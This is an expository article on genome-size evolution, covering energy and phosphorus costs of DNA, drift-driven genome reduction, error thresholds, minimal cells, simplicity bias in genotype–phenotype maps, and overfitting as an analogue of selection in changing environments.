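Making a gene's protein takes far more energy than making its DNA. A bacterial cell holds about 1,700 protein molecules from an average gene. If each has 330 amino acids, and each amino acid takes about 30 ATP, making them all takes 17 million ATP, 170 times as much as making the 1,000 base pairs that encode them. A blog post on Lynch and Marinov's paper, *the cost of new gene* (2015), concludes that an animal can have a lot of junk DNA, and a lot of junk RNA made from it, but not much junk protein. This may be why spare copies of genes so often lose their function in animals.

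Selection does seem to respond to energy differences this small in bacteria. Making an amino acid takes between 12 ATP, for glycine, and 71, for tryptophan. Lynch's chapter cites a study in which the amino acids in *E. coli*'s most abundant proteins take nearly 10% less energy to make, on average, than those in its rarest proteins. The saving is only 1% in yeast but 3% in a flour beetle, so it does not always increase with population size.

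Researchers dispute the ATP figures, which include the energy that a cell forgoes when it builds with its food instead of burning it. According to *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, Lynch and Marinov's estimate of the ATP required for an amino acid is at least 84 times too high for *E. coli*. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, calculates that *E. coli* would need 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose to meet Lynch's estimates, which is impossible. The dispute is mainly about whether complex cells could have evolved without mitochondria, the structures that make most of their ATP.

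The contrast between bacteria and animals holds despite the criticism. Even with opportunity cost left out, a bacterium would need about 20,000 ATP for 1,000 base pairs, and the disadvantage would still be nearly 50 times the drift barrier. The two sides also give similar figures for DNA's share of the energy budget. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, which argues that bacteria would run short of energy if they evolved towards complex cells, puts DNA replication at about 2% of a growing microbe's budget. Lynch's figures give 1.5% for *E. coli*.

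### Shortness in a test tube and in the ocean

In 1967 the American biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues set up an experiment that selected RNA almost entirely for copying speed. They mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of nucleotides. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 transfers, shortening the interval to five minutes by the end. Most of the RNA's sequence was useless in the tube, because it no longer had to encode the virus's coat or part of the copying enzyme. Shorter molecules were copied faster and so left more copies. By the last transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length and could no longer infect bacteria.

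Free-living organisms rarely have so much to discard, but some have very little spare DNA left. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant bacteria in the sea, has about 1.3 million base pairs, less than a third as many as *E. coli*. When biologists sequenced it in 2005, the typical gap between neighbouring genes was three bases. *Efforts to Minimise the Bacterial Genome as a Free-Living Growing System* notes that it also has few dead genes and few transposons, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves around a genome. Biologists attribute this to *streamlining*, or selection for less DNA because copying useless DNA takes resources. *Pelagibacter* has an enormous effective population, so even deletions with a tiny benefit could spread. But a compact genome alone doesn't show that selection made it compact.

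Better evidence comes from other ocean microbes, for which the scarce resource is often phosphorus or nitrogen. Each base pair contains two phosphorus atoms. Caceres, Krasovec and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size*, compared this with the least phosphorus a cell can live on. For the tiny green alga *Bathycoccus prasinos*, the minimum is about 54 million atoms. Where phosphorus limits its growth, losing 100 useless base pairs gives it an advantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For the giant diatom *Coscinodiscus wailesii*, the same loss gives an advantage of about 4 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to matter. In the ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, one extra base pair is enough of a disadvantage for selection to overcome drift, while in the largest diatoms it takes nearly a million.

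The model also predicts that long insertions should be rarer where phosphate is scarce. The team tested this on 8,260 insertions and deletions in six species of small green algae, using DNA from seawater sampled around the world. Insertions of ten or more bases had markedly lower frequencies in phosphate-poor water than in phosphate-rich water. Long deletions did not have higher frequencies in phosphate-poor water, perhaps because they usually remove something useful from genomes this compact.

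### Losing genes is not the same as losing length

Bacteria in the laboratory can lose DNA quickly, and selection can drive the loss without favouring a shorter genome for its own sake. In *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, Lee and Marx (2012) grew 32 populations of the leaf bacterium *Methylobacterium extorquens* for 1,500 generations on methanol, succinate, a mixture of the two, or each in turn. About 80% of the populations lost overlapping pieces of the same region, up to 10% of the genome. They also reduced ten other lineages to a single cell at every transfer, which makes drift overwhelm selection. None of these lost the region. When Lee and Marx cut the same pieces out of the ancestor, the largest deletion gave an advantage of up to 15% on succinate.

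The bacteria gained mostly by losing particular genes that were a burden in the flask, rather than by having less DNA to copy. A benefit from copying less DNA should have grown with the length of the deletion and been similar on every food. But two deletions of about 300,000 base pairs each had quite different effects, and the largest deletion was a handicap when the bacteria switched from succinate to methanol. The size of the advantage also suggests another cause, since by Lynch's figures copying 600,000 base pairs takes only about 0.2% of a typical bacterium's energy budget. The deletions also left the bacteria less resistant to an antibiotic and to arsenate.

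Lenski's *E. coli* populations also lost unneeded genes. All twelve lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, through deletions of between 1,600 and 7,000 base pairs. These deletions raised fitness by 1 to 2%, but having less DNA would by itself raise it by at most about 0.002%. The deletions also occurred unusually often, which helps to explain why every population had one. After 50,000 generations, the average genome was only a little over 1% shorter than the ancestor's.

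Genomes that shrank only because shorter ones take fewer resources to copy would do so too slowly for such an experiment to show it. Deleting 10,000 useless base pairs gives a bacterium a selective advantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With that advantage, the shorter type needs about 400,000 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, eight times as many as the bacteria had.

### The limit that mutation sets

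Copying errors put a separate limit on length, which the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971. Suppose that the best sequence in a population has *L* sites at which any error does harm, and that each site has a probability *u* of a copying error. The probability of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. Suppose also that the best sequence produces σ copies for every copy that an average competitor produces. Ignoring the rare errors that restore it, the ratio of the best sequence to the rest changes by a factor of σe^(−*uL*) in each generation. The best sequence lasts only if this factor is greater than 1, and taking logarithms gives

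*L* < ln σ / *u*.

This limit is the *error threshold*. Many RNA viruses make roughly one error per 10,000 bases. If the best sequence copies itself ten times as fast as its competitors, ln σ is 2.3 and *L* must stay below 23,000. At 30,000 sites, only 5% of copies would be perfect, and the ratio of the best sequence to the rest would halve every generation. A hundredfold speed advantage would raise the limit only to 46,000, while a tenfold lower error rate would raise it to 230,000.

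*L* counts only the sites at which errors do harm. Adding 20,000 useless bases to a functional sequence of 10,000 does not change the chance of copying the functional part correctly. The threshold therefore limits only how much functional sequence a genome can maintain, and the total length can be many times greater. Cells are usually far below this limit. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* makes about three errors per hundred million bases, the highest rate on record for any cellular organism. Even if its best sequence were only twice as good as the rest, it could maintain about 22 million functional sites, far more than the roughly one million bases in its whole genome.

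Useless DNA does create some risk, because a mutation in it can disrupt a nearby gene. If an insertion adds 30 sites where a mutation would do this, and each site mutates once in a hundred million copies, the disadvantage is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. In a diploid population, selection could act against the insertion despite drift only if the effective size were above about 1.7 million, and most animals have smaller effective populations.

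### Genomes that shrink by drift

Some of the smallest genomes belong to bacteria with small effective populations, in which selection for shortness should be weakest. *Buchnera aphidicola*, which lives inside the cells of aphids, has lost about 77% of its ancestral genome. *Hodgkinia cicadicola*, which lives in cicadas, has only 144,000 base pairs, about a ninth as many as *Pelagibacter*. Few bacteria pass from a mother insect to her offspring, so drift is strong. The host supplies much of what the bacteria need, which makes many of their genes unnecessary, and drift also allows harmful mutations to disable some useful genes. These bacteria hardly ever pick up DNA from other bacteria, so a lost gene rarely returns.

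In bacteria, deletions tend to remove more DNA than insertions add. This deletion bias clears away disabled genes, which would otherwise remain as debris. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* describes two lines of *E. coli* that evolved mainly by drift. One lost 38,355 base pairs, nearly all of them in a single deletion, and the other lost 3,106. The first lost DNA at least 831 times as fast as *Buchnera* does now, and the second at least 67 times as fast. *Buchnera* probably has little DNA left that it can survive losing.

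Redundancy partly determines which genes are lost first. According to *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, reduced genomes tend to keep many protein families but few members of each. A bacterium in a stable environment can do without spare copies, though losing them makes it less able to withstand change. *Buchnera* and *Pelagibacter* both have compact genomes, but for nearly opposite reasons.

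### Why animals and plants have so much DNA

Most bacteria have 1 million to 10 million base pairs, single-celled eukaryotes usually have 10 million to 100 million, and animals and land plants have 100 million to 10 billion. Genes account for little of the difference, since by Lynch's count most bacteria have fewer than 5,000 protein-coding genes and most animals and plants have 15,000 to 30,000. The rest of the difference is mainly DNA that doesn't encode proteins, much of it left by transposons.

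Lynch and John Conery proposed in *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (2003) that drift explains this pattern. They estimated the product of effective population size and mutation rate from the harmless variation within species, and found that it falls as genome size rises. On their account, transposons and other slightly harmful insertions accumulate in small populations. When selection is weak, mutation determines whether a genome grows or shrinks. *Buchnera*'s genome shrank because mutation in bacteria mostly removes DNA, whereas transposons add DNA in many animals and plants.

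Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland objected in 2010 that related species are not independent evidence. Mammals, for instance, may all have large genomes and small populations because they inherited both from the same ancestors. When Whitney and Garland allowed for shared ancestry, the correlation disappeared, though Lynch disputed their statistics. Comparing close relatives avoids much of this problem. *GTDrift* (Bénitière, Duret and Necsulea, 2024) cites such a comparison in crustaceans, where species with small effective populations had larger genomes than their sister species.

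How strongly selection opposes extra DNA also depends on the burden it places on the cell, not just on population size. Among the ocean microbes that Caceres and colleagues studied, effective population sizes vary about a hundredfold, but the burden of the same 100 base pairs varies about a millionfold, because some cells need so much more phosphorus than others. In that group, differences in burden probably matter more than differences in drift. *Evolutionary constraints on yeast protein size* lists drawbacks beyond energy and nutrient use that tend to accompany large genomes. These include slower cell division and, in plants, less success at invading disturbed ground. Selection may therefore oppose extra DNA in animals and plants more strongly than the ATP figures suggest.

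Large populations can also evolve long genomes. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* reports on self-copying computer programs that started with 15 instructions. The median length rose to 35 instructions in populations of ten individuals and to 36 in populations of 10,000, while populations of 50 had the shortest genomes. Small populations grew longer genomes mostly by fixing slightly harmful insertions, and large populations by fixing rare beneficial insertions, so a long genome doesn't prove that selection was weak.

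### The minimal cell

An organism can grow more slowly when its genome is cut to little more than the genes it needs. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made such an organism from *Mycoplasma mycoides* by removing most of the genes it could live without. Their first attempt, based on existing knowledge of the genes, did not produce a living cell. *Trimming the genomic fat* explains that many genes turned out to be "quasi-essential", meaning a cell survives without them but grows poorly. The version that lived had 531,000 base pairs, about half the original number, and took about 180 minutes to double, compared with 60 for the original.

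In *Evolution of a minimal cell* (2023), Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues compared the evolution of a slightly modified minimal cell, with 493 genes, and the 901-gene strain it came from. At first, the minimal cell was 53% less fit in direct competition. The team grew four populations of each strain for 2,000 generations, with at least 20 million cells at every transfer. By the end, the minimal cells were as fit as the 901-gene strain had been at the start. The 901-gene strain had also improved, so the minimal cells had not necessarily caught up with it.

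The minimal cells recovered through changes to their remaining genes, including some that help build the cell membrane. *Experimental Evolution Expands the Breadth of Adaptation to an Environmental Gradient* describes a similar recovery in *E. coli* with artificially shortened genomes, which grew steadily faster as they evolved. An organism with a short genome can therefore be fit once selection has had time to adjust its remaining genes to one another.

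The longer strain's genome showed little tendency to shrink. Moger-Reischer and colleagues identified only eleven deletions in it, the largest of 7,047 base pairs, although the minimal cell lives without about 400 of that strain's genes. Natural selection could have produced the smaller genome only through a series of deletions, and the cells carrying each one would have had to survive competition with full-length cells. Many of the genes the engineers removed probably helped the cells grow.

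## Why simple forms arise more often by mutation

Many biological forms are easy to describe. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and collaborators including Kamaludin Dingle and Iain Johnston think that much of this simplicity comes from mutation. In their account, random changes to genes produce forms with short descriptions far more often than forms with long ones, a tendency they call *simplicity bias*, so selection acts mostly on simple forms. Selection for a shorter genome would not explain this simplicity, because it concerns the length of a form's description, whatever the length of the genome that produces it.

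### From random typing to a bound

Random typing produces a short program far more often than the long text that the program prints. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) apply this reasoning to genes, because mutation changes the instructions that development turns into a form.

The exact version comes from algorithmic information theory. If a general-purpose computer reads random binary digits as a program, it has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of receiving any particular program of *n* digits. The shortest program for an output *x* has *K*(*x*) digits, so the probability of *x* is at least 2^(−*K*(*x*)). Leonid Levin proved in his coding theorem that all the longer programs for *x* together raise this probability by at most a constant factor.

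A genotype–phenotype map is not a general-purpose computer, but half of the result still holds for it. Anyone who knows the map could, in principle, run it on every genotype and count how often each form appears. They could then give short code words to frequent forms and long ones to rare forms, as Morse code gives a single dot to the letter E. A form with probability *P* needs a code word of about log₂(1/*P*) digits. The map and the code word together describe the form completely, so

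*K*(*p*) ≤ log₂(1/*P*(*p*)) + *c*,

where *p* is the form and *c* is roughly the length of a description of the map. For example, if one genotype in 1,000 produces a form, ten digits are enough to pick it out once the map is known. A frequent form must therefore be simple, provided that the map is simple too. A rare form can be simple or complex, since nothing forces a map to produce every simple form often.

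Rearranging the inequality gives an upper limit on *P*(*p*). Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis put it into a usable form in 2018:

*P*(*p*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*p*) − *b*).

*P*(*p*) is the probability that a genotype chosen at random produces the form *p*. *K̃*(*p*) is an estimate of the form's description length, usually from a compression program. The constants *a* (positive) and *b* depend on the map but are the same for every form. They account for the digits needed to describe the map itself and for the estimate's scale, which may differ from that of the true description length. If *a* is 1, each extra digit of description halves the limit, so a form with 20 extra digits has a limit about a million times lower.

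### When the bound applies

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, list four conditions under which simplicity bias should appear. There should be many more genotypes than forms, because if each genotype produced its own form, all forms would be equally likely. There should also be many different forms. The map from genotype to form should have a short description, so that the pattern in a form comes from the genes and not from the map. The map should also not produce forms that a compression program wrongly classifies as random, such as the digits of pi.

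Their test of a map with a long description shows why the third condition matters. The genotype is a string of 15 binary digits, which a fixed table of 225 random numbers converts into another string of 15 digits. The table contains far more information than any genotype, and simple outputs were no more frequent than complex ones. A simplified model of protein folding also showed no simplicity bias, although it has about 33 million sequences and only about 100,000 shapes. The most frequent shapes in that model are only ten to a hundred times as common as the rarest, so any kind of bias could only be small.

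Johnston and his co-authors argue that many biological maps meet the conditions, because the physical rules that turn sequence into shape hardly change as molecules get longer. This is plausible for folding molecules but harder to check for an embryo, where the "map" includes the egg and the animal's surroundings as it develops. Outside biology, researchers have found the same bias in systems including artificial neural networks and models of financial markets.

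### Symmetry in proteins and tiles

Many proteins work in clusters, which are often symmetrical. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 clusters from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and sorted them by which parts bind to which. They estimated a cluster's complexity as the smallest number of different binding surfaces from which it could assemble. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, one on each side of the protein, because every copy binds to the next in the same way. An irregular cluster of six may need many more. They found that 76.8% of the 1,778 six-part clusters had one of three binding patterns, and that six-part clusters in the archive were far more symmetrical than the range of possible ones.

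Either mutation or selection could explain this pattern, since symmetrical clusters might also work better. The team therefore simulated a case in which symmetry has no advantage. Square tiles represent proteins, and a genome of 384 binary digits specifies which edges of 16 types of tile stick together. Assembly starts with one tile and adds others wherever edges match. The finished shape is called a polyomino. A genome has zero fitness if its shape grows without limit or differs between attempts. Otherwise, fitness depends only on the shape's size and is highest at exactly 16 tiles.

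There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. Seventeen of them look the same after a quarter turn, and five of those also have all the mirror symmetries of a square. In 50,000 simulated populations of 100 genomes each, about 15,000 of the outcomes (30%) were one of these 17 shapes. If all the shapes had been equally likely, the expected number of such outcomes would have been 0.065.

Selection explains why the populations ended up with 16 tiles, but not which of the 13 million shapes they formed. The researchers also generated 100 million random genomes and recorded the shape each produced. How often a shape arose in this sample closely predicted how often it became fixed in the evolving populations. Symmetrical shapes arise often because they leave most of the genome free to vary. If a shape depends on 40 fewer binary digits than another, about 2⁴⁰ times as many genomes can produce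 it, other things being equal.

The curve relating frequency to complexity was nearly the same for real protein clusters as for tiles. The authors conclude that protein clusters are so symmetrical mainly because of the variation that mutation supplies. The simulation shows that mutation alone could produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that symmetry is also beneficial in real cells. The authors also attribute the closeness of the match partly to chance.

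### RNA and the yeast cell cycle

RNA gives a more direct comparison, because a computer can predict fairly accurately a strand's secondary structure, the pattern of which bases pair with each other. Strands of 30 bases have about 3 million possible secondary structures, but the 40,554 natural strands that Johnston and his co-authors examined had only 17,603 of them, and simpler structures were much more common. A structure's frequency among random sequences predicted its frequency in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. For strands of 100 bases, grouped by overall shape, the correlation was 0.92.

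Strands of 126 bases have about 10¹² possible overall shapes. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, cite a result showing that all 68 shapes biologists have found in nature are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection was still necessary, because a random sequence would rarely do a useful job, but it seems to have produced workable molecules using only a minute fraction of the possible shapes. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, suggest this is because small differences in structure may matter little for what the molecule does. If many shapes are about equally useful, the most frequent ones will usually evolve first.

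The team's last example is a behaviour rather than a shape. A standard model of how yeast cells divide has 60 equations and 156 adjustable quantities, such as reaction rates. Johnston and his co-authors varied these quantities at random five million times and recorded when the amount of one key protein complex rose and fell. Simple curves were far more common than complicated ones, and the curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent. This is weaker evidence than the RNA comparison because it concerns a single curve, and a dividing cell may need a steady rise and fall in each cycle, so selection could also explain the result.

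### Frequent arrival against higher fitness

In the tile simulations, all the shapes of the right size were equally fit. The bias can also matter when the simpler form is less fit, because selection can't favour a fitter form that hasn't arisen yet. Louis and a colleague call this effect the *arrival of the frequent*.

Suppose a simple form has an advantage of *s* = 0.01 over the existing one, and a complex form has an advantage of *s* = 0.1. Suppose also that, in a population of 10,000, mutation produces the simple form once every 100 generations and the complex form once every 100,000. By Kimura's approximation of 2*s*, each new copy of the simple form has about a 2% chance of becoming fixed, and each of the complex form about a 20% chance. A copy that will become fixed therefore appears about once in 5,000 generations for the simple form and once in 500,000 for the complex form. The simple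 form is about 100 times as likely to become fixed first, although its advantage is only a tenth as large.

The result depends on the two forms rarely being present together. The simple form takes roughly 1,800 generations to spread, and a successful copy of the complex form has a less than 1% chance of appearing in that time. In a population of a billion with the same mutation rates, the simple form would arise 1,000 times per generation and the complex form once. A successful copy of the complex form would appear within about five generations and take over while the simple form was still rare.

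Martin and her co-authors tested the effect with biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented for *The Blind Watchmaker* to show what selection can do. A biomorph has nine whole-number genes. Eight set the directions and lengths of lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. Each simulated population had 500 members and started with one biomorph. Only two others could replace it, and mutation produced the less fit of the two about 50 times as often as the fitter one. At every fitness value they tried, the fitter biomorph was unlikely to become fixed first. The less fit one usually took over before the fitter one had appeared, and a larger fitness advantage would not have made the fitter one appear sooner.

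These simulations were set up to favour the frequent form. Every other biomorph had a fitness of zero, mutations were fairly rare, and no single mutation led from the frequent form to the fitter one. A population that reached the frequent form was therefore stuck with it. If such a mutation had existed, the fitter form would eventually have arisen and probably taken over.

Over very long periods, the number of genotypes matters much less. Sella and Hirsh derived that, at equilibrium, a haploid population spends time with a form in proportion to the number of genotypes that produce it, multiplied by its fitness raised to a power of about 2*Ne*. Suppose that 1,000 times as many genotypes produce the simple form as produce the complex one. At an effective size of 10,000, the fitness difference in the example above would favour the complex form by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰⁰. The simple form's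 advantage in genotypes could offset a fitness disadvantage of only about 0.035%. Simplicity bias should therefore have lasting effects mainly where forms are almost equally fit, or where the fitter form is so hard to reach that the population never gets there.

### Why simple forms survive mutation

A form that many genotypes produce is usually also *robust*, meaning that a mutation often leaves it unchanged. In their study of biomorphs, Martin and her co-authors limited the eight line genes to whole numbers from −3 to 3 and the ninth gene to whole numbers from 1 to 8. The resulting 46,118,408 genotypes produce about 9.8 million distinguishable figures. About 9 million come from only two genotypes each, while some of the simplest come from 100,000 or more.

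When the ninth gene is 2, the biomorph is a stem with two branches. Only three of the eight line genes affect this figure, so the other five can have any of their seven values, which gives 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Changing the sign of the gene that moves the branches sideways only swaps left and right, so 33,614 genotypes produce the same figure, or about one in 1,400 of all genotypes. Mutations in five of the nine genes have no effect on it, so its robustness is about 56%. If genotypes had been assigned to figures at random, a mutation would leave this one unchanged only about once in 1,400 times.

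Each unused gene multiplies the number of genotypes by seven but adds only one ninth to robustness. Robustness therefore rises with the logarithm of a form's frequency, and biologists have found the same relationship in models of RNA, proteins and gene networks. Simplicity bias in biomorphs also has causes other than unused genes. When Martin and her co-authors fixed the ninth gene at 8, so that every figure branched the same number of times, simple figures were still the most frequent. A plain vertical line, for instance, appears whenever the three genes for sideways movement are zero, almost regardless of the other genes' values.

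Robustness can itself be an advantage, though usually a small one. If one offspring in 1,000 carries a new mutation in the relevant genes, a form that withstands every such mutation has at most 0.1% more surviving offspring than one that withstands none. Robustness may have a larger effect on later evolution, because a population can drift through the many genotypes that produce a robust form, and single mutations can produce different new forms from different genotypes. Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple, robust parts may be easier to combine into complex structures, because a part can gain a new binding surface without losing its old function. They have not shown that complex organisms evolved this way.

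### From one form to the next

Evolution doesn't draw genotypes at random from all possible ones. It changes existing genotypes a little at a time, so the more relevant quantity is the probability *P*(*x*→*y*) that a mutation turns form *x* into form *y*. The corresponding bound is

*P*(*x*→*y*) ≤ 2^(−*aK̃*(*y*|*x*) − *b*),

where *K̃*(*y*|*x*) is an estimate of the extra information needed to describe *y* once *x* is known. If *x* is the string "abb", then "abbabbabb" needs very little extra, because it is *x* three times over. The extra information is small when *y* resembles *x* and also when *y* is very simple. A mutation should therefore usually leave a form nearly as it was or turn it into something simple. It should rarely produce a form that is both complex and very different.

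Dingle and colleagues tested this on five models, including a daily biological clock and the growth of seal teeth. In most of them, transitions that needed more extra information tended to be less likely. The evidence from the protein-folding model was inconclusive. The researchers were much less successful at predicting how steeply the limit falls as the extra information increases, so the limit is more useful for judging which of two transitions is more likely than for calculating the probability of either.

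Teeth are a good test because biologists also have experiments and fossils. In the seal model, random settings produced teeth with few cusps (the points on the crown) more often than teeth with many. In experiments on real animals, interfering with tooth development is also more likely to simplify a tooth than to add cusps. Yet teeth have become more complex in most groups of mammals. Dingle and his co-authors think that diet often outweighed the bias towards simple teeth, because chewing plants requires more complex teeth than slicing meat. They also mention cases in which teeth became simpler again, possibly after the demands on them eased.

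Leaves may have followed the bias more closely. Flowering plants have tended to keep simple leaves or return to them. Srivastava and her co-authors cite a 2025 model of leaf development by Malone and colleagues, in which a developmental bias towards simpler leaves could account for trends in the family tree of plants without any selection, though selection may still have played a part.

### The objection from the brain

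The neuroscientists Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf objected in *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures* that this work leaves out the pressure towards asymmetry. They cite a study of the human brain in which 91.1% of the regions of the cortex differed significantly in surface area between left and right, and 76.5% differed in thickness. They argue that asymmetry helps a complex brain do several things at once, spares it from duplicating every processing unit, and reduces interference between its two halves in controlling movement.

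Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, accept that asymmetry can be useful, in brains and elsewhere. They point out that symmetry is only one way of having a short description. The branching of the lungs, for example, can follow a simple repeated rule without being symmetrical. The brain scans also did not measure description length. With more than 17,000 people, the study could detect very small average differences, and a brain with slightly unequal halves may take little more to describe than one with equal halves. Functional differences between the hemispheres, such as those in language, support the objection better, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that these are much stronger than the anatomical ones.

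If the reply is right, earlier forms should be simpler than later ones, and random mutations should tend to simplify. The first prediction is a weak test, because life that began simple would probably produce its complex forms later whatever the supply of variation. The second is a better test, and the experiments on teeth support it. A complex organ can fail to develop in many ways, and most of them leave something simpler. This does bias mutation towards simplicity, but many of the simpler organs it produces may be useless.

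### Complex forms and long genomes

Simplicity bias can make one simple form far likelier than one complex form without making the typical mutant simple, because there are many more complex forms. There can be about a million forms with a description length of 20 binary digits, but only about a thousand with a length of 10. If each of the more complex forms is a thousand times less likely, the two groups arise about equally often. Martin and her co-authors found that the complexity of randomly generated biomorphs varies widely for this reason.

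Selection over many generations can also reach forms that mutation almost never produces in one step. Most of the biomorphs that Dawkins pictured in his book are complex and come from very few genotypes. He reached them by choosing among the offspring in each generation. A random genotype has about a 9 in 100 million chance of producing a beetle-shaped biomorph like one of his, but 13 mutations can lead to it from a single dot. Selection can find the beetle quickly if each step is an improvement, but the population may get stuck if some steps are not. Srivastava and her co-authors cite simulations on biomorphs in which 68% of populations ended at a form that no single mutation could improve, though not necessarily the best form. The other 32% were still moving among equally fit genotypes after a million steps.

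The bias may also be weak or absent in traits that many genes affect slightly, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. A population usually already varies in both directions in such traits, so selection can act without a rare new form arising first. Body height is one example, and it also has no pattern to compress. Overall brain size is another, so simplicity bias does little to explain why human brains evolved to be larger. The bias is more relevant to the pattern by which a brain develops, but it has so far been tested only on molecules, simple models and organs such as teeth.

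A simple form also doesn't imply a short genome. Every genome in the tile simulations had 384 binary digits, whether it produced a perfect square or a ragged shape, and every biomorph had nine genes. The simplest forms were frequent because they left so much of the genome unused. Selection might later remove the unused part, but only in populations where carrying it reduces fitness enough for selection to overcome genetic drift.

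## How costs and changing environments favour simple rules

A bias in mutation can make simple forms common even when complex ones are just as fit. Selection can also favour simplicity directly, if a simple rule keeps working after conditions change and a more complicated one does not. Statisticians call the complicated rule's problem *overfitting*. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through ten measurements, errors included, and then predict the eleventh badly. A straight line often predicts the eleventh better, even though it misses most of the first ten.

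In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) worked out when the same thing happens to organisms. In their model, too much complexity is a handicap even though it takes no energy or materials.

### Selection as a form of learning

They start from the replicator equation, which describes selection and nothing else:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) ∝ *xᵢ*(*t*) · *fᵢ*(*t*).

Here *xᵢ*(*t*) is the share of the population that belongs to type *i* in generation *t*, and *fᵢ*(*t*) is that type's fitness. The sign ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. Bayes' rule for changing one's beliefs in the light of evidence has the same form:

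*p*(*H* | *E*) ∝ *p*(*H*) · *p*(*E* | *H*).

The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely it made the evidence. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and the evidence is twice as likely under one of them, that one ends up with probability two thirds. Similarly, if two types are equally common and one leaves twice as many offspring, it makes up two thirds of the next generation. Types correspond to hypotheses and fitness to the likelihood of the evidence, so results about which hypotheses become most probable in the long run also apply to which types become most common.

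Each organism in the model is a rule that turns cues, such as temperature, into traits, such as the thickness of a membrane. In the main simulations the rule is a three-by-three table of numbers that converts three cues into three traits. Its complexity is the number of entries that aren't zero, so "simple" means having few adjustable parts, whatever the length of the genome. The environment has a table of the same kind that gives the correct traits for any set of cues, and its complexity is measured the same way. In every generation all the organisms receive the same random cues, and those whose traits are closer to the correct ones are fitter. Random noise also shifts the correct traits slightly, to represent influences on fitness that the cues don't reveal. Rappeport and Nitzan sorted organisms into classes by complexity and gave each class 2,000 members with randomly chosen entries.

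The class of organisms that eventually took over was usually the one whose complexity matched the environment's, even though the fittest organism in any one generation usually belonged to the most complex class. Organisms with too few adjustable numbers could not produce the right responses. Those with too many did well in one generation because they happened to suit its cues and noise, but did much worse in the next. Rappeport and Nitzan call this *overfitness*.

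A complex organism could avoid the problem if its surplus numbers happened to be close to zero, but this is rare. With the distribution used in the simulations, a surplus number lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. Only about one in 25,000 organisms with four surplus numbers would have all four that close, and a class has only 2,000 organisms.

### The Occam factor

The growth of a whole class depends on more than its best member. If *f** is the fitness of the best member in a given generation, and *x̃* is that member's share of its own class, then the fitness of the class is

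*F* = *f** · *x̃*(*t*) / *x̃*(*t* + 1).

Learning theorists call the fraction on the right the *Occam factor*, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. It is small when the best member was rare and is quickly becoming common, which means most of the class is doing badly.

Suppose a complex class starts with equal numbers of two types, A and B. In each generation, one type has a fitness of 1 and the other 0.5. Every type in a simple class always has a fitness of 0.8. If A is the better type in the first generation, its share of the complex class rises from a half to two thirds. The Occam factor is 0.75, so the complex class as a whole has a fitness of 0.75, less than the simple class, although it contains the fittest type. What happens next depends on whether A remains the better type. The table gives the size of each class before rescaling, starting from 1.

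| Generation | Simple class | Complex class, A always better | Complex class, A and B alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

When A is always better, the complex class overtakes the simple one in the third generation. When the better type alternates, the complex class falls further behind every time because it keeps shifting towards a type that is about to do badly.

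The simple class also led early in the simulations. Randomly chosen complex rules have lower fitness on average than simple ones, but their fitness varies more. A class at first grows at the average fitness of its members, which favours simple classes. Selection within a class then raises that average, initially by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so complex classes improve faster. Complex classes eventually took over where the environment was complex enough to reward them.

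They can do so only if the environment stays the same for long enough. When Rappeport and Nitzan replaced the correct table with a new one of equal complexity every 50 generations, the search for the best members of every class had to start again, and classes simpler than the environment came to dominate. In this model, complex environments favour complex organisms but frequent change favours simple ones, although biologists have mostly treated an environment's complexity and its rate of change as closely related.

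What counts as frequent environmental change depends on the strength of selection, because weaker selection takes longer to make the best members of a class common. If selection were a hundred times weaker than in these simulations, a change every 5,000 generations should have about the same effect as a change every 50 generations does here.

The result is less exact for other kinds of rule. When small neural networks replaced the tables, more complex environments still favoured more complex organisms, but the two no longer matched one to one. The model also leaves out recombination and cases in which a type's fitness depends on what other types do, such as arms races between predators and prey. Its organisms can't sense which environment they are in. An animal that notices the season and adjusts to it may do better with a complicated rule than with a simple one that is tolerable all year.

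The most serious omission is mutation. Every type that will ever exist is present at the start, so a complex lineage can't gradually bring its surplus numbers closer to zero, or evolve a better rule after the environment changes. Mutation might therefore remove complex organisms' disadvantage, or it might equally add to it, since they have more numbers for it to disturb. The outcome depends on how quickly each kind of organism can adapt, which depends partly on how its parts are connected.

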